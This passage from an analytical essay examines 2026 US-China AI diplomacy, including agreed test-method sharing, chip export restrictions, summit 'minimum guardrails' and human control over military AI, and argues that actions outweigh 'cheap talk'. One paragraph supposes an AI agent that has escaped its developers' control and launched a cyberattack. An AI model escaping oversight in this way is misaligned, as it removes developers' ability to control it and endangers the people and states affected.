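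On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though Trump gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump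 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

Most of this is what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "cheap talk". Joining a dialogue requires so little of a government that even an aggressive one would do it. Regular meetings are still useful because they provide new evidence as leaders change and give the two sides a place to negotiate stronger commitments. Sharing test methods could eventually help each side check the other's claims, though it does not give either side access to the other's models.

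The incident channel could help Washington convince Beijing that a cyberattack came from an AI agent that had escaped its developers' control, and so prevent a mistaken retaliation. But it cannot show what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. The promise of human involvement does not show this either, since a president could personally order a disarming strike that AI had planned.

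Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the new chip restrictions than from the summit. Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that when a government's words and actions conflict, rivals tend to believe the actions. Washington may have good reasons to restrict chips, but the restrictions make a large and lasting American lead more likely, which a frightened Chinese government would want to prevent. Nothing the two governments have announced would seriously penalise the United States for later using such a lead against China.
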